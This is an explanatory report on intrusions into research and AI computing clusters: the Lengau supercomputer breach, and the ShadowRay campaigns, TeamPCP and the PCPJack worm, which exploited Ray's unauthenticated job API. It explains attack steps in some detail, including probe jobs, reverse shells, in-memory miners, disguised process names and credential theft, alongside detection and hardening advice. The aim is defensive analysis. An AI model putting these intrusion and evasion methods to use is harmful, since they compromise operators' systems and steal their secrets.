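Lengau belongs to the Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC) in Cape Town, which is part of the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research organization. On May 25, 2026, users noticed that the whole cluster was slow. The CHPC shut down the compute nodes, reinstalled them all from a clean copy and let users back in, according to emails to users cited in MyBroadband's *South Africa’s flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026). On May 30, another attack forced the CHPC to take Lengau offline again.

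Reinstalling the compute nodes removes a mining program from them, but it does not invalidate stolen passwords, delete files the intruders have left on the shared storage, or fix the weakness that let them in. The CHPC had reopened the machine while it was still investigating the cause, and it has not explained how the attackers returned or whether they were the same people.

The intruders had installed software to mine cryptocurrency. MyBroadband estimated that mining on Lengau's nine GPU nodes would earn only 51 rand (about $3) a day, while mining Monero on its 1,368 ordinary nodes could earn thousands of rand (some hundreds of dollars) a day.

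The breach did more than slow users' jobs. On May 30 the CHPC told users that their usernames, passwords, private keys and data on the file system had likely been compromised. It disconnected the cluster from the internet, and users could not reach their stored files. On June 2 it expected the outage to last until at least June 8. Lengau delivered 992 million core hours (one processor core working for one hour) in its first six years, according to Janse van Rensburg's 2022 CHPC talk, *An Untapped Opportunity for Humanities and Social Sciences*. At that average rate, researchers lost about 4 million core hours over nine days offline.

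The CSIR's public statements were more reassuring than the emails. Its spokesperson, Kulani Chauke, said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised research data, but confirmed that the breach appeared to have affected credentials and keys, according to The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline*. Both accounts can be true if the intruders could open users' files but left no trace of doing so. The email is therefore the safer guide for users with confidential data.

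### The risk of an old machine

In August the science minister, Blade Nzimande, answered a member of parliament's question about which technical and governance failures had allowed the breach. He blamed "vulnerabilities associated with the legacy high-performance computing system" and said some components were aging or no longer fully supported by their manufacturers, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed*. The published accounts don't name a particular flaw.

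Lengau went into service in 2016. Janse van Rensburg's 2022 slides list its operating system as CentOS 7.1, a free version of Linux. CentOS 7's developers stopped issuing security patches on June 30, 2024, according to Red Hat (2024), which sells a replacement. The CHPC may have upgraded Lengau or bought extended support since then. If it did neither, the machine had gone almost two years without regular patches when the intruders broke in.

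Each newly published flaw remains open on an unsupported system unless administrators switch off the affected feature, pay someone to write a patch or replace the operating system. Two serious flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, became public in the month before the attack. Each let an ordinary user gain root access with an attack program that anyone could download. EGI SVG's *Advisory-EGI-SVG-2026-12* (2026), from the European research computing organization's vulnerability group, gave sites until May 13 to fix the first flaw or shut down the affected services. EGI SVG's *Advisory-EGI-SVG-2026-14* (2026) set a deadline of May 16 for the second, although some versions of Linux had no patch yet.

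Lengau's problems began nine days after the later deadline. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has linked either flaw to the attack. Very old systems are sometimes unaffected by new flaws because the faulty code was added after their version came out, and an intruder on an unpatched machine could have used many older flaws instead.

Replacing a cluster's operating system is much harder than updating an office computer. Davenport noted that waiting for running jobs to finish can take a week or more. The new system must also work with the storage software, the fast network and the job scheduler, and the vendor of any one of these may have stopped supporting it. Even well-supported clusters have compatibility problems. After Hamburg University of Technology shut down its cluster because of serious kernel flaws, some nodes had only limited access to the main storage, according to the university's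 *HPC Back to Stable Operation* (2026). Lustre, the storage software, had no official version yet for the newest Linux releases, so the staff were building one themselves. Lengau also uses Lustre, and in 2022 the CHPC had only about 35 employees for all its systems, including researchers and trainers.

Nzimande listed the planned and completed repairs: tighter control of administrator accounts, a review of user accounts, better separation within the network, faster patching, and monitoring for unusual workloads and logins. Security specialists from another part of the CSIR, the organization the CHPC belongs to, helped with the investigation, although the minister called them independent. The CHPC's parent program is also having the repairs checked, which Nzimande described as independent assurance, and the CSIR has started an internal review that could lead to disciplinary action.

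The more lasting repair is to replace Lengau with a machine four times as fast. The first phase was due by the end of November 2026 and the rest by March 2027, according to w.media's *Crypto-mining attack hits Lengau supercomputer as South Africa readies upgrade* (2026). The CHPC plans to keep Lengau running during the change to let research continue, so it must protect the old system for some months longer.

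### What a seller reveals and what an operator reveals

The Tianjin samples are better evidence than the seller's account of the break-in, because a thief has good reason to lie about how they got in, especially if the method still works. Tianjin's customers can check the samples better than the outside experts can, because a company that recognizes its own unpublished files knows that they leaked. This check only works for customers whose files are in the samples.

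The CHPC's confirmation establishes that a break-in happened, and its early emails gave users enough information to act on. The emails were more candid than the later public statements, probably because users had to know which passwords and keys to replace. In a reply three months later, the minister added a general cause but did not explain how the attackers got in or how long they had been there before May 25. RIKEN reported how many keys were stolen at Fugaku and how many of them had no passphrase. The CHPC has published neither comparable figures nor indicators of compromise, and without those indicators administrators at other universities cannot check for the same intruders.

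## How did attackers take over exposed Ray clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign?

Attackers took over Ray clusters in 2023 and 2024 without needing stolen logins like those used in the 2020 intrusions in Europe. Ray, the framework that spreads Python and AI work over a cluster, did not require a login. In March 2024 Oligo, an Israeli security company, described the attackers' method in detail, with screenshots and network addresses, but did not name any victims. It called the attacks ShadowRay.

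### Running other people's code is the point of Ray

Ray's *Key Concepts* describes a cluster as one head node, which manages the cluster, and any number of worker nodes. A researcher submits a Python program as a job, and Ray divides it into tasks and sends them to machines with enough free resources. The autoscaler, a program on the head node, can add workers when tasks request more resources than the cluster has, and it removes idle workers.

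Researchers follow their work on the dashboard, a web page on the head node that lists the machines and jobs. Programs can also submit new jobs to the same address through an interface called the Jobs API, so the dashboard can be used to control the cluster as well as monitor it. Oligo talked to industry experts who did not know the Jobs API was there.

On an academic cluster, users log in before they submit jobs, and each job runs with its user's permissions. Ray did not require a login by default. Bishop Fox (2023), a security testing company, noted that Ray's documentation described an optional certificate check. But even with the check on, administrators could not let someone view the dashboard without also letting them run jobs.

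Ray's developers left security to the network around the cluster. Ray's *Security*, as it stood in April 2024, told the people who run a cluster to keep untrusted machines away from it, because anyone who can reach these services can run any program on it. Ray does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection," the page adds. (S3 is Amazon's file storage service.)

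Researchers need Ray to run code that nobody has approved in advance, because they may change a training program ten times in a day and want to run each new version on the whole cluster. But Ray also doesn't check who is sending the code. If the dashboard's port is open to the internet, a stranger can submit a job made up of ordinary system commands, and the cluster runs them and returns the output. Bishop Fox warned that an attacker could get into the operating system of every node this way. The attack requires no stolen password or malformed data, and it appears in the job history like any other job.

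### How private dashboards ended up on the internet

By default, the Ray dashboard accepted connections only from the machine it ran on, according to Ray's documentation from April 2024. Oligo was wrong to write that the dashboard "always" accepts connections from every network its machine is attached to.

The default is impractical on many clusters, though. Teams often run Ray in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs, partly sealed off from the rest of the machine. A dashboard that accepts only local connections can't be reached from outside its container, so Ray's instructions for these users were to open it to all connections. This is still safe if a firewall blocks the port. But if a colleague later opens the firewall to check on a job from home, the two settings together let anyone on the internet control the cluster, much as a combination of settings let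 the intruders into Fugaku.

Some of Ray's official examples were also risky. In April 2024, Ray's dashboard guide carried a "Danger" warning against exposing the dashboard publicly without authentication. But the same guide included an example for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, that made the dashboard available to anyone who could reach the user's own computer. The guide advised against using this method in production, but people copy examples. By September 2026, Ray's developers had removed the risky setting.

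### Flaw or feature?

Bishop Fox reported the missing login to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, on August 28, 2023. Another researcher, Sierra Haex, reported it at about the same time through a platform owned by the security company Protect AI, but those reports did not lead to a fix because Anyscale considered the behavior intentional. In November, Protect AI published several other flaws in Ray, along with a ready-made attack module that used the open Jobs API, so attackers then needed very little skill.

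Ray's lack of a login requirement was listed in the public vulnerability catalogue on November 28, 2023, as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale fixed the four other flaws that researchers had reported around that time but not this one, and explained why in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), two days after the listing.

Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run code on request. One of the other flaws let a visitor run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address. Anyscale fixed it, but pointed out that the visitor gained nothing new, because the dashboard would already run code for anyone who asked. By the same reasoning, a missing login is harmless on a network where everyone is entitled to run jobs, and Anyscale had told users to run Ray only on such networks.

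It also worried that users might trust a login and stop isolating their clusters, while other routes in stayed open. This is a serious argument, because the Jobs API is only one of the ways to run code on a Ray cluster, and a password on the dashboard alone would not have protected the others. Bishop Fox found that a second service, on a different port, would also run a stranger's commands. Ray's components also send each other Python objects in a format that can carry code.

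The researchers' best argument is that people make mistakes with firewalls, and an attacker should not gain full control because of one mistake. Isolating a Ray cluster from the internet also fails if the attacker is already on the local network. For example, if someone in the office opens an infected attachment, the attacker can use that person's laptop to take over the cluster. Bishop Fox therefore advised users to keep Ray's services off local networks too.

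The researchers had support from outside the dispute. Four days before Oligo published its findings, two Google employees explained in *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine* (Bernsen and Thomas, 2024) that a Ray cluster runs arbitrary code for anyone whose request reaches the head node. They recommended network rules to control what could reach Ray, and a Google service that checks users' identities before letting them through. Anyscale could reply that it had been telling users to do exactly this.

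Both sides described the software's behavior the same way but disagreed about how much a software maker should do for users who ignore or never read its instructions. Anyscale partly conceded the point in November 2023, when it wrote that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release, without giving a date. Until then, users who wanted protection had to arrange it themselves, as a reply in the Ray forum thread *Securing the Ray clusters* also said.

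### What "disputed" did to the warning

The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still lists the vulnerability as disputed and includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray should run in a strictly controlled network. The CVE catalogue can mark an entry as disputed when someone contests it, and its operators don't rule on who is right.

Many companies rely on scanners that compare their software with a database of known flaws, and Oligo warned that many scanners ignore disputed entries. OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not list this flaw in March 2024.

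The omission was a mistake. According to Socket, a company that checks open-source packages for security problems, the OSV team had confused disputed entries with rejected ones. The dispute over Ray exposed the error, and changing one line of code restored more than 500 vulnerabilities to the database. GitHub's entry for the Ray flaw also needed a correction.

Chainguard, which distributes prebuilt versions of vLLM, a program for running language models, described the flaw in contradictory ways. It marked one build "not affected" in *CGA-6v3r-ch3m-465f* and gave Anyscale's position as the reason. It marked another build "fix not planned" in *CGA-49f8-3xr9-jgmp*, with the comment that Ray provides no authentication. Someone who saw only the first notice would have had no reason to check the firewall.

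A scanner that listed the flaw would not have solved the problem either, because such scanners check version numbers, and in early 2024 there was no fixed version to install. They also can't detect whether a port is open to the internet. But an alert with a severity score of 9.8 would probably have led many administrators to investigate.

### Remote shells first, then miners

Oligo published its findings on March 26, 2024. Much of its evidence came from the exposed dashboards, where any visitor could see Ray's job history, which still contained the attackers' commands. Oligo also published output from inside compromised machines, including lists of GPUs and open connections to mining servers.

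Some of the attackers first tested whether a cluster would run their code by submitting a job with a short, disguised Python script. The script made the cluster look up an internet address on a free public server that security testers also use. The attackers learned from the lookup that the job had run, and they also got the cluster's address. An attacker could send the same job to many clusters and wait to see which responded.

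Next, the attackers opened reverse shells, in which the compromised machine connects out to the attacker's computer and takes commands from it. Firewalls often block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones, so a reverse shell can keep working even after the owner closes the dashboard's port.

The attackers also tried to gain root. One script they downloaded for this was a publicly available tool that none of the 59 scanners on VirusTotal flagged. On many clusters they did not need the script, because Ray was already running as root. The job histories show that the attackers repeatedly read the file of hashed passwords, which only root can normally open on Linux.

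Finally, the attackers installed miners. Oligo found three kinds, including versions of XMRig, a common mining program, that ran only in memory and left no file on disk for a scanner to find. Ray's autoscaler would not have reacted to the miners, because it responds to the resources tasks request, not to how busy the processors are. Ray could therefore keep assigning legitimate work to a GPU that a miner was already using, and the owner would see slow jobs.

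Mining software has to send account details to the server that pays for its work, so the attackers' commands contained theirs. Oligo looked up one account on the public ranking of a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings, and found it in 148th place out of 3,216.

Oligo's starting date for the campaign, September 5, 2023, is uncertain. A caption in its report describes a reverse shell that ran on a Ray cluster that day, which is evidence of an attack. The text says that the breach "might have started" then because an address linked to the first miner had accepted connections on the relevant port since that day, but this shows only that a server was running. The earliest miner that Oligo noticed dates from February 21, 2024.

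If the September date is right, someone was attacking Ray clusters eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and twelve weeks before the CVE appeared. The attackers could have found the flaw without a leak of that report, since Ray had no login by design and anyone who tried the software could have noticed. Oligo told TechTarget, in *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, that it did not consider the flaw a zero-day. Oligo's own report says the attacks had lasted "at least 7 months," but September 5 to March 26 is a little under seven.

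Oligo thought that the same attackers had hit many of the clusters and that they probably belonged to an established hacking group. The repeated addresses and techniques are better evidence of the same attackers than of an established group, because XMRig, the root script and the public test server were free for anyone to use, and Protect AI's attack module had been available since November.

### More to lose than computing time

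AI programs often need to use other services. A customer support system might read a company's database, send text to a model at OpenAI and post the result in Slack. The program needs a password or a token, a string of characters that works like a password, for each service. Developers commonly pass these to the program as environment variables, settings that other programs running under the same account can usually read. An attacker's job on a Ray cluster can usually read them for the same reason.

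| What Oligo found exposed | What it said a thief could do |
|---|---|
| Database passwords | Copy whole databases, and in some cases alter or encrypt them |
| Cloud accounts | Take customer data, code and other secrets |
| OpenAI tokens | Use up the company's credit |
| Hugging Face tokens | Open private models, or replace them with altered ones |
| Stripe tokens | Drain payment accounts |
| Slack tokens | Read the company's messages and send new ones |
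| SSH private keys | Log in to other machines, including the rest of the cluster |
| Administrator rights in Kubernetes | Infect other programs and steal their secrets |

Suppose a small company rents a GPU machine for $5 an hour, and an attacker runs a cryptocurrency miner on it for a weekend. The company loses $240 of computing time, and the loss stops when someone shuts the machine down. But if the machine also stored the password to a database of 50,000 medical records, the attacker can keep using that password until the company changes it. Changing it doesn't retrieve any records the attacker has already copied, and the company may also have to hire investigators, inform the patients and replace every other secret on the machine.

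The most powerful credentials on a Ray cluster may be the ones its nodes receive by default. Ray has to be able to start new machines, so on Amazon's cloud these credentials gave full permission to manage machines and stored files. An attacker who stole them could reach much more than the cluster. In a test, Bishop Fox obtained them through one of the flaws that Anyscale later fixed, then used them to take over an existing machine as root. It warned that an attacker could also try to get them by submitting a job.

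Oligo also found AI models running on compromised clusters, including one that was answering users' questions in real time. An attacker on these clusters could have read or changed the questions and answers, copied the model, or tampered with a model in training. Tampering would be especially hard to fix, because checking a model for subtle changes is much harder than checking a program file, and a company that suspects tampering may have to retrain from a clean copy.

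Most of these harms were possible but not confirmed. Oligo documented that attackers ran miners, opened shells and took scrambled passwords. It also showed that they could access the other secrets, but not that anyone emptied a payment account, copied a particular database or altered a model. The victims should still have replaced every secret, since a thief can read an environment variable without leaving a trace. Oligo reported the exposed OpenAI tokens to OpenAI and contacted many of the affected companies.

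### How many clusters?

Oligo's report refers to "thousands" of compromised servers, "hundreds" of compromised clusters and "thousands of companies and servers" exposed to attack. The first two can both be right, because a cluster contains several machines.

The number of companies in The Record's headline, *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*, is harder to defend. Oligo told TechTarget that it had seen around 500 exposed addresses, which "could equate to hundreds of organizations." Its researchers cautioned that one address might serve anywhere from one user to millions, so the number of people affected is unknown.

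Censys, a company that scans the whole internet for exposed machines, separately counted 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), published two days after Oligo's report. Some owners may already have closed theirs by then. Censys did not check whether anyone had broken in, and its figure may include machines that were not really open. It found a login page on 77% of the hosts. Ray had no login page of its own, so either another service on the host supplied the page or someone had put an access check in front of the dashboard. Afghanistan ranked second among the affected countries, although it is an unlikely location for so many AI clusters.

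Both counts suggest that only a few hundred clusters were exposed at any one time, whereas people had downloaded Ray's container image roughly five million times by late 2023. Although one cluster can account for thousands of downloads, most Ray users had probably followed Anyscale's advice or been protected by their firewalls.

### Where the billion dollars came from

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. It did not publish the calculation, but it said that renting a GPU machine from Amazon could cost up to $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would pay for about 1,165 machines for a year.

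The number of machines is plausible for a few hundred clusters, but the price is implausible if it was applied to all of them. It was the top of Amazon's range, and Nvidia's A6000, the one GPU model that Oligo named as an example, is a workstation card that costs much less to rent. Large customers also rarely pay the on-demand rate. At $5 an hour, the same 1,165 machines would cost about $51 million a year.

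The attackers did not have the machines for a year, either. Oligo's report came 34 days after the first miner it noticed. Renting 1,165 machines for that long would cost about $93 million, even at $98 an hour each and assuming the attackers took all of them on the first day. The billion dollars is therefore best read as a generous price for a year's use of the hardware, not as a measure of the victims' losses or the thieves' earnings, which are usually far below the rental price of the machines they use.

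Oligo had a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. It sells software that monitors programs while they run, and it argues in its report that other kinds of security tools can't detect attacks like these. It also invites readers of the report to book a briefing.

MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) is a useful summary of the campaign, but it adds no new evidence to Oligo's report. MITRE is a US nonprofit whose public catalogue of attacks is a standard reference for defenders. Its entry lists ten techniques that the attackers used between September 2023 and March 2024, and it cites only Oligo's report for each one.

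Independent sources confirm how the attack works. Bishop Fox demonstrated it, Google employees described it, and Ray's documentation explains it. Censys confirmed that hundreds of dashboards appeared to be exposed. But Oligo is the only source for the break-ins, the secrets and the September date, and no victim has publicly supported or corrected its account.

### Anyscale's port checker

Anyscale first responded that none of its customers had reported malicious activity linked to the flaw. This was weak reassurance for other Ray users. Anyscale's paying customers were not at risk because they use a hosted version of Ray with authentication turned on, and people who had set up the free version themselves had no particular reason to report a break-in to Anyscale.

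The day after Oligo's report, Anyscale released a free tool, described in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. An administrator runs a small program on the head node, and also on the workers for a more thorough check. The program lists the ports that Ray is using and sends the list to an Anyscale server. The server then tries to connect to those ports from the internet, as an attacker would, and reports whether it succeeded. The tool works with every version of Ray.

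Anyscale acknowledged the tool's limits. It tests the dashboard's usual port, so it can miss a dashboard that a firewall exposes through a different outside port, such as 9000, and give the administrator a false all-clear. It can also raise a false alarm, because it doesn't check what is listening on an open port or whether it asks for a password. It doesn't look for intruders who are already inside, so a cluster with a reverse shell would pass if its port had just been closed.

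The larger problem was that administrators had to know about the tool and choose to run it. Those who had missed the warnings in Ray's documentation could easily miss the tool too. Anyscale planned to build the check into Ray 2.11, due in April 2024, which would at least give it to users who upgraded.

Anyscale promised a login for Ray in 2023 but didn't add it until November 2025, and it was still optional in August 2026, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026). By then, attackers had used exposed Ray clusters to build a self-spreading botnet, as Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes.

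## How did attacks on Ray become self-spreading?

In early November 2025, Oligo found attackers using hijacked Ray clusters to search the internet for more exposed Ray dashboards. This way of spreading was new, but the attackers still got in as they had in the first campaign, by submitting a job to any dashboard they could reach. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay 2.0 and the attackers IronErn440, the name they used on GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code.

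### From one cluster to the next

Ray lets a program choose which machine a task runs on. Once inside a cluster, the attackers submitted a job that listed every working machine and ran the malware on each one. They did not need to steal a login or exploit another flaw to take over the whole cluster.

Captured clusters sent the same kind of test job used in the first campaign to Ray dashboards elsewhere on the internet. When a machine responded, the attackers sent it the full set of malware, and the new cluster then began testing others. The probes therefore came from the addresses of many unrelated companies and laboratories, which are harder for defenders to block than a single scanning server.

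Oligo called this a worm, a program that spreads without help. The attack it described fits that word only loosely, because the attackers received each response and sent the full malware in a separate step. They may have automated that step. Oligo thought the campaign was automated because it recovered quickly each time a website removed the attackers' files. Oligo did not report how many clusters the victims infected and how many the attackers found by scanning from their own machines.

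Ray's dashboard also helped the attackers fix their mistakes, because it shows the output of every job, including error messages. When a script failed because it lacked permission, the attackers could read the error and submit a corrected version.

### Supplies from GitLab and GitHub

Every 15 minutes, each captured machine downloaded a script from the attackers' GitLab repository and ran it. The attackers could update all the captured machines by editing one file. Companies seldom block GitLab or GitHub, because their own programmers need them. Machines in China got a version of the script that used download routes that work there.

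GitLab removed the repository on November 5, after Oligo reported it. The attackers opened a new one on GitHub on November 10. GitHub blocked their account on November 17, but they had another within two hours.

Removing a repository stops updates to the machines that depend on it, but miners already running on them keep running. The attackers had also opened reverse shells and added their own SSH key to the root account on at least one machine, and they could still submit new jobs through any dashboard that remained open. On one victim's machines, two reverse shells started on September 21 and 26 were still running on November 2, apparently unnoticed by the owner for five to six weeks.

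The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency, but Oligo reported that they also took a password that gave full control of a company's production database. They also aimed a tool for knocking servers offline at a port that mining pools often use, perhaps to attack competitors. One machine had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, AI models and datasets. Oligo wrote that the archive would expand to petabytes, but that would require a compression ratio of more than 4,000 to 1, which is not believable for files of that kind. Oligo did not show that anyone had copied the archive.

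### Hiding from the owners

The malware counted the processors in a cluster and asked Ray for 60% of them. Oligo described this as a limit on processor use, but it also found compromised machines running at 99% or 100%. One of Oligo's captions describes full load on 60% of a cluster, which may explain the difference. Ray uses the requested number to decide where to place jobs and does not stop a program from using more.

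An alarm that triggers when the whole cluster averages 90% would miss this. An administrator could catch it by comparing the load with the jobs users report submitting. A cluster with no work should be almost idle at night, so a steady 60% needs an explanation. The cloud provider's processor graphs help because the provider measures from outside the machine, where an intruder with root access cannot alter the result.

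The attackers also gave their processes harmless names. One looked like a kernel worker, a routine part of Linux, and a miner ran as a system service called "dns-filter". A real kernel worker has no program file on disk, so finding such a file shows that the process is fake. For an ordinary process, Linux can show which file it started from, and an administrator can check whether that file belongs to software the site installed. A malware scanner would also have had a fair chance of detecting the malware, since 28 of the 65 on VirusTotal flagged a miner from the GitHub phase.

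The miners sent encrypted traffic through the port that secure websites use. Encryption doesn't hide where traffic goes, so the network's records of connections and name lookups would have shown a server in constant contact with a mining pool.

GPU use is harder to judge. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs at 0% use even though something occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Oligo took this as a sign of a hidden miner, but an idle language model loaded in memory would look the same. Power use would distinguish the two, because a mining GPU draws several times as much electricity as an idle one. Nvidia's monitoring tool reports the power draw and lists the programs using each GPU. An intruder with root access could tamper with that tool, so a reading from the server's power supply is more trustworthy where one is available.

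Finally, the attackers' scripts killed rival miners and processes using more than 25% of a processor, and blocked connections to competing mining pools. This removed cruder miners that might have alerted the owner, but Oligo reported that it also killed legitimate jobs. Training runs that stop without a cause in their own code are therefore a warning sign. So are new firewall rules, which an administrator can find by comparing the machine's settings with a saved copy.

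### Did a language model write the malware?

Oligo thought a language model had written much of the code. The scripts contained long explanations, pointless status messages and tidy error handling. One comment, "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", reads like a chatbot request that ended up in the program. The attackers later removed the comments.

This is reasonable evidence, but people also write comments like these, and attackers copy code from each other. Oligo recognized published demonstrations of the Ray attack in the code the group used to get in. A record of the conversations with the model, from the attackers' computers or from the company that ran it, would be stronger evidence, but Oligo had no such record.

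Uri Katz, Oligo's director of research, later said the malware had changed quickly, "clearly with the help of AI", in CyberScoop's *Open-source software’s archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought*, published in August 2026. Speed is weaker evidence of AI use than the comments, because attackers who can read their victims' error messages and update every machine from one file can work quickly without AI. A model probably wrote some of the code and may have saved the attackers time. They did not need one to get in, because an open dashboard also runs handwritten commands.

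### What the figure of 230,000 means

Oligo reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. Its charts came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Oligo acknowledged that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It said only that "a portion" of the total was vulnerable or already compromised.

The 230,000 figure counts servers accessible from the web, but it is easy to mistake for a count of victims. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* described the figure correctly, but its next sentence said that many servers belonging to startups and research organizations "have been compromised in this campaign". Oligo had written that many of the *exposed* servers belonged to such owners.

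The figure of 230,000 is doubtful even as a count of exposed servers. In March 2024, Censys counted 315 and Oligo around 500. In November 2025, Oligo gave the earlier number as "a few thousand", while a caption describing a tenfold increase to more than 200,000 implies about 20,000. Growth from 500 to 230,000 would be 460-fold in twenty months. Ray had become more popular, but hardly by that much. Part of the increase is probably due to honeypots, imitation Ray servers that the first campaign gave researchers a reason to build. A search may also count a machine several times if it answers on several ports.

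Nobody seems to have published a second count from late 2025. More Ray servers were probably exposed then than in early 2024, but 230,000 is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate. The number of compromised servers is unknown. The attackers' first-place rank in a mining pool is little help in estimating it, because the pool had only a little over 100 miners.

Oligo's evidence is better for individual victims. Oligo showed one captured cluster with more than a thousand machines, which it said would cost over $3 million a year to rent. For a thousand machines, that is about 34 cents an hour each, a normal price for servers without GPUs. This estimate is much more believable than Oligo's billion-dollar figure for the first campaign.

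### The link to TeamPCP

In August 2026, *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) attributed the campaign to TeamPCP, a group that had since become notorious. According to CyberScoop, TeamPCP had put malicious code into more than 1,000 open-source packages in less than four months. One of its targets was LiteLLM, which many programs use to send requests to language models.

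Some of the best evidence came from GitLab's login records, which strongly suggest that the people who controlled a captured Ray cluster also ran the repository. Between October 15 and November 2, 2025, reverse shells from the cluster connected to one internet address. The connections all ended on November 2, and over the next two days someone logged in to the ironern440 account from the same address.

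It does not show that they were TeamPCP, which Lumelsky and Elbaz inferred mainly from a domain name and a server. On July 26, 2025, a captured Ray cluster ran a command to download a script from a domain that TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed as its official website. In February 2026 the domain pointed to a server that had received reverse shells from Ray clusters the previous autumn. A group has little reason to advertise someone else's domain as its own, although criminals do share and rent servers.

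The researchers also traced the group back to 2020, through an older operation that used the same script names, folder names and backup server. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that they could not be sure whether TeamPCP had changed its name, shared members with the older group or only worked closely with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* included that caveat, but CyberScoop reported that TeamPCP "was also responsible for attacks dating back to 2020". Infosecurity Magazine also reported that GitLab and the security company Mandiant had worked with Oligo on the investigation.

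*Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns*, from Sophos, another security company, supports the narrower claim that TeamPCP attacked Ray. It describes a TeamPCP worm from December 2025 that used exposed Ray dashboards, among other services. Australian police arrested two alleged members of the group in August 2026, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-09* (2026).

### A worm that evicted its rivals

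By then TeamPCP had a competitor. On April 28, 2026, researchers at SentinelOne found a program they named PCPJack. It began by deleting TeamPCP's tools from the machines it infected, and it reported back on whether it had replaced them.

PCPJack is closer to a true worm than ShadowRay 2.0 is. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* explains that an infected machine downloads the lists of addresses that cloud providers publish and scans them for exposed services, including Ray. When one responds, the program also scans the neighboring addresses. If it finds a Ray cluster, it submits a job that installs a copy of PCPJack, without waiting for the operator. It also tries known flaws in websites whose names it takes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

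Inside a victim's network, PCPJack collects SSH private keys and reads the known_hosts file and command history to find machines where those keys might work. The Stakkato intruder used known_hosts files the same way in 2004, but by hand.

The biggest difference from ShadowRay 2.0 is that PCPJack does not mine cryptocurrency. It steals passwords and keys for cloud accounts, databases, email services, Slack and cryptocurrency wallets. A second set of tools on the same server also looked for OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Because PCPJack does no mining, an administrator watching for high processor or GPU load would see nothing unusual. Better signs of infection are an unfamiliar job in Ray's history, a new service called "sys-monitor", or a server that contacts Telegram, which the operator used to send commands and receive stolen data.

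SentinelLABS suspected a former TeamPCP member because the program resembled the group's early work, but said it had no evidence of who was responsible. The code searched for logins to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. This search could be left over from an older tool or could be a language model's mistake. The report describes the program in detail but gives little information about its victims. The program's Telegram login was invalid when the researchers tested it, so it is unclear how much stolen data was reaching the operator at that point.

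### An attack through the browser

Anyscale had always told users to protect Ray by isolating it. A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let attackers bypass that isolation through a web browser inside the isolated environment.

Suppose a developer runs Ray on a laptop, with a dashboard that accepts connections only from the laptop itself. The developer then opens a malicious web page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. The page's code runs in the browser, which is on the laptop, so its requests to Ray are local. Two protections should have stopped them:

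- Ray rejected requests from browsers, which it recognized by a label starting with "Mozilla". But Firefox and Safari let a page's code change the label.
- Browsers normally keep one website's code from controlling another site. An attacker can defeat this with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name first leads to the attacker's server and then switches to the laptop's own address. The browser then treats Ray as part of the attacker's website.

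The page could now submit a job that Ray would run. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not stop this, because the request came from the developer's own browser. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) adds that attackers could use the same method to reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network. Chrome did not let pages change the label, so this attack did not work in Chrome.

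A researcher at Oligo had suggested the label trick, and another researcher, then at Socket, turned it into a working attack. Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025. Ordinary scanners can find this flaw because, unlike the missing login, it has a fixed version.

On August 17, 2026, almost nine months later, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*). Federal civilian agencies had three days to deal with it. Anyscale's Saglam called the listing accurate and urged users to upgrade, but did not identify any attacker or victim, so the scale of the attacks is unknown.

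### Is Ray's login on by default?

Ray 2.52.0 added the token authentication that Anyscale had promised. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced it three days after Oligo published its report on ShadowRay 2.0. Every user of a cluster and every machine in it uses the same token, and Ray rejects requests without it.

The login was off by default, and OSV describes it as "disabled-by-default". The announcement had described it as initially "opt-out", which would mean that it was on unless users disabled it. The security company VulnCheck treated the disabled default as a flaw in itself, which NVD lists as CVE-2025-34351.

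The default has since begun to change, according to Ray's documentation:

| Ray version | Cluster that a script starts on one machine | Head node that an administrator starts by command |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No token login | No token login |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the user turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On | On if the machine already has a token; otherwise off, with a warning |
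| 2.61 | On | On; refuses to start without a token |

Version 2.59 therefore protects developers' laptops by default, which helps against attacks through the browser. It doesn't fully protect the larger clusters that ShadowRay 2.0 exploited, because an administrator who has never created a token can still start a cluster without a login. Ray's user guide describes version 2.61 as a change to prepare for, while its development documentation already describes every cluster as requiring a login unless someone disables it.

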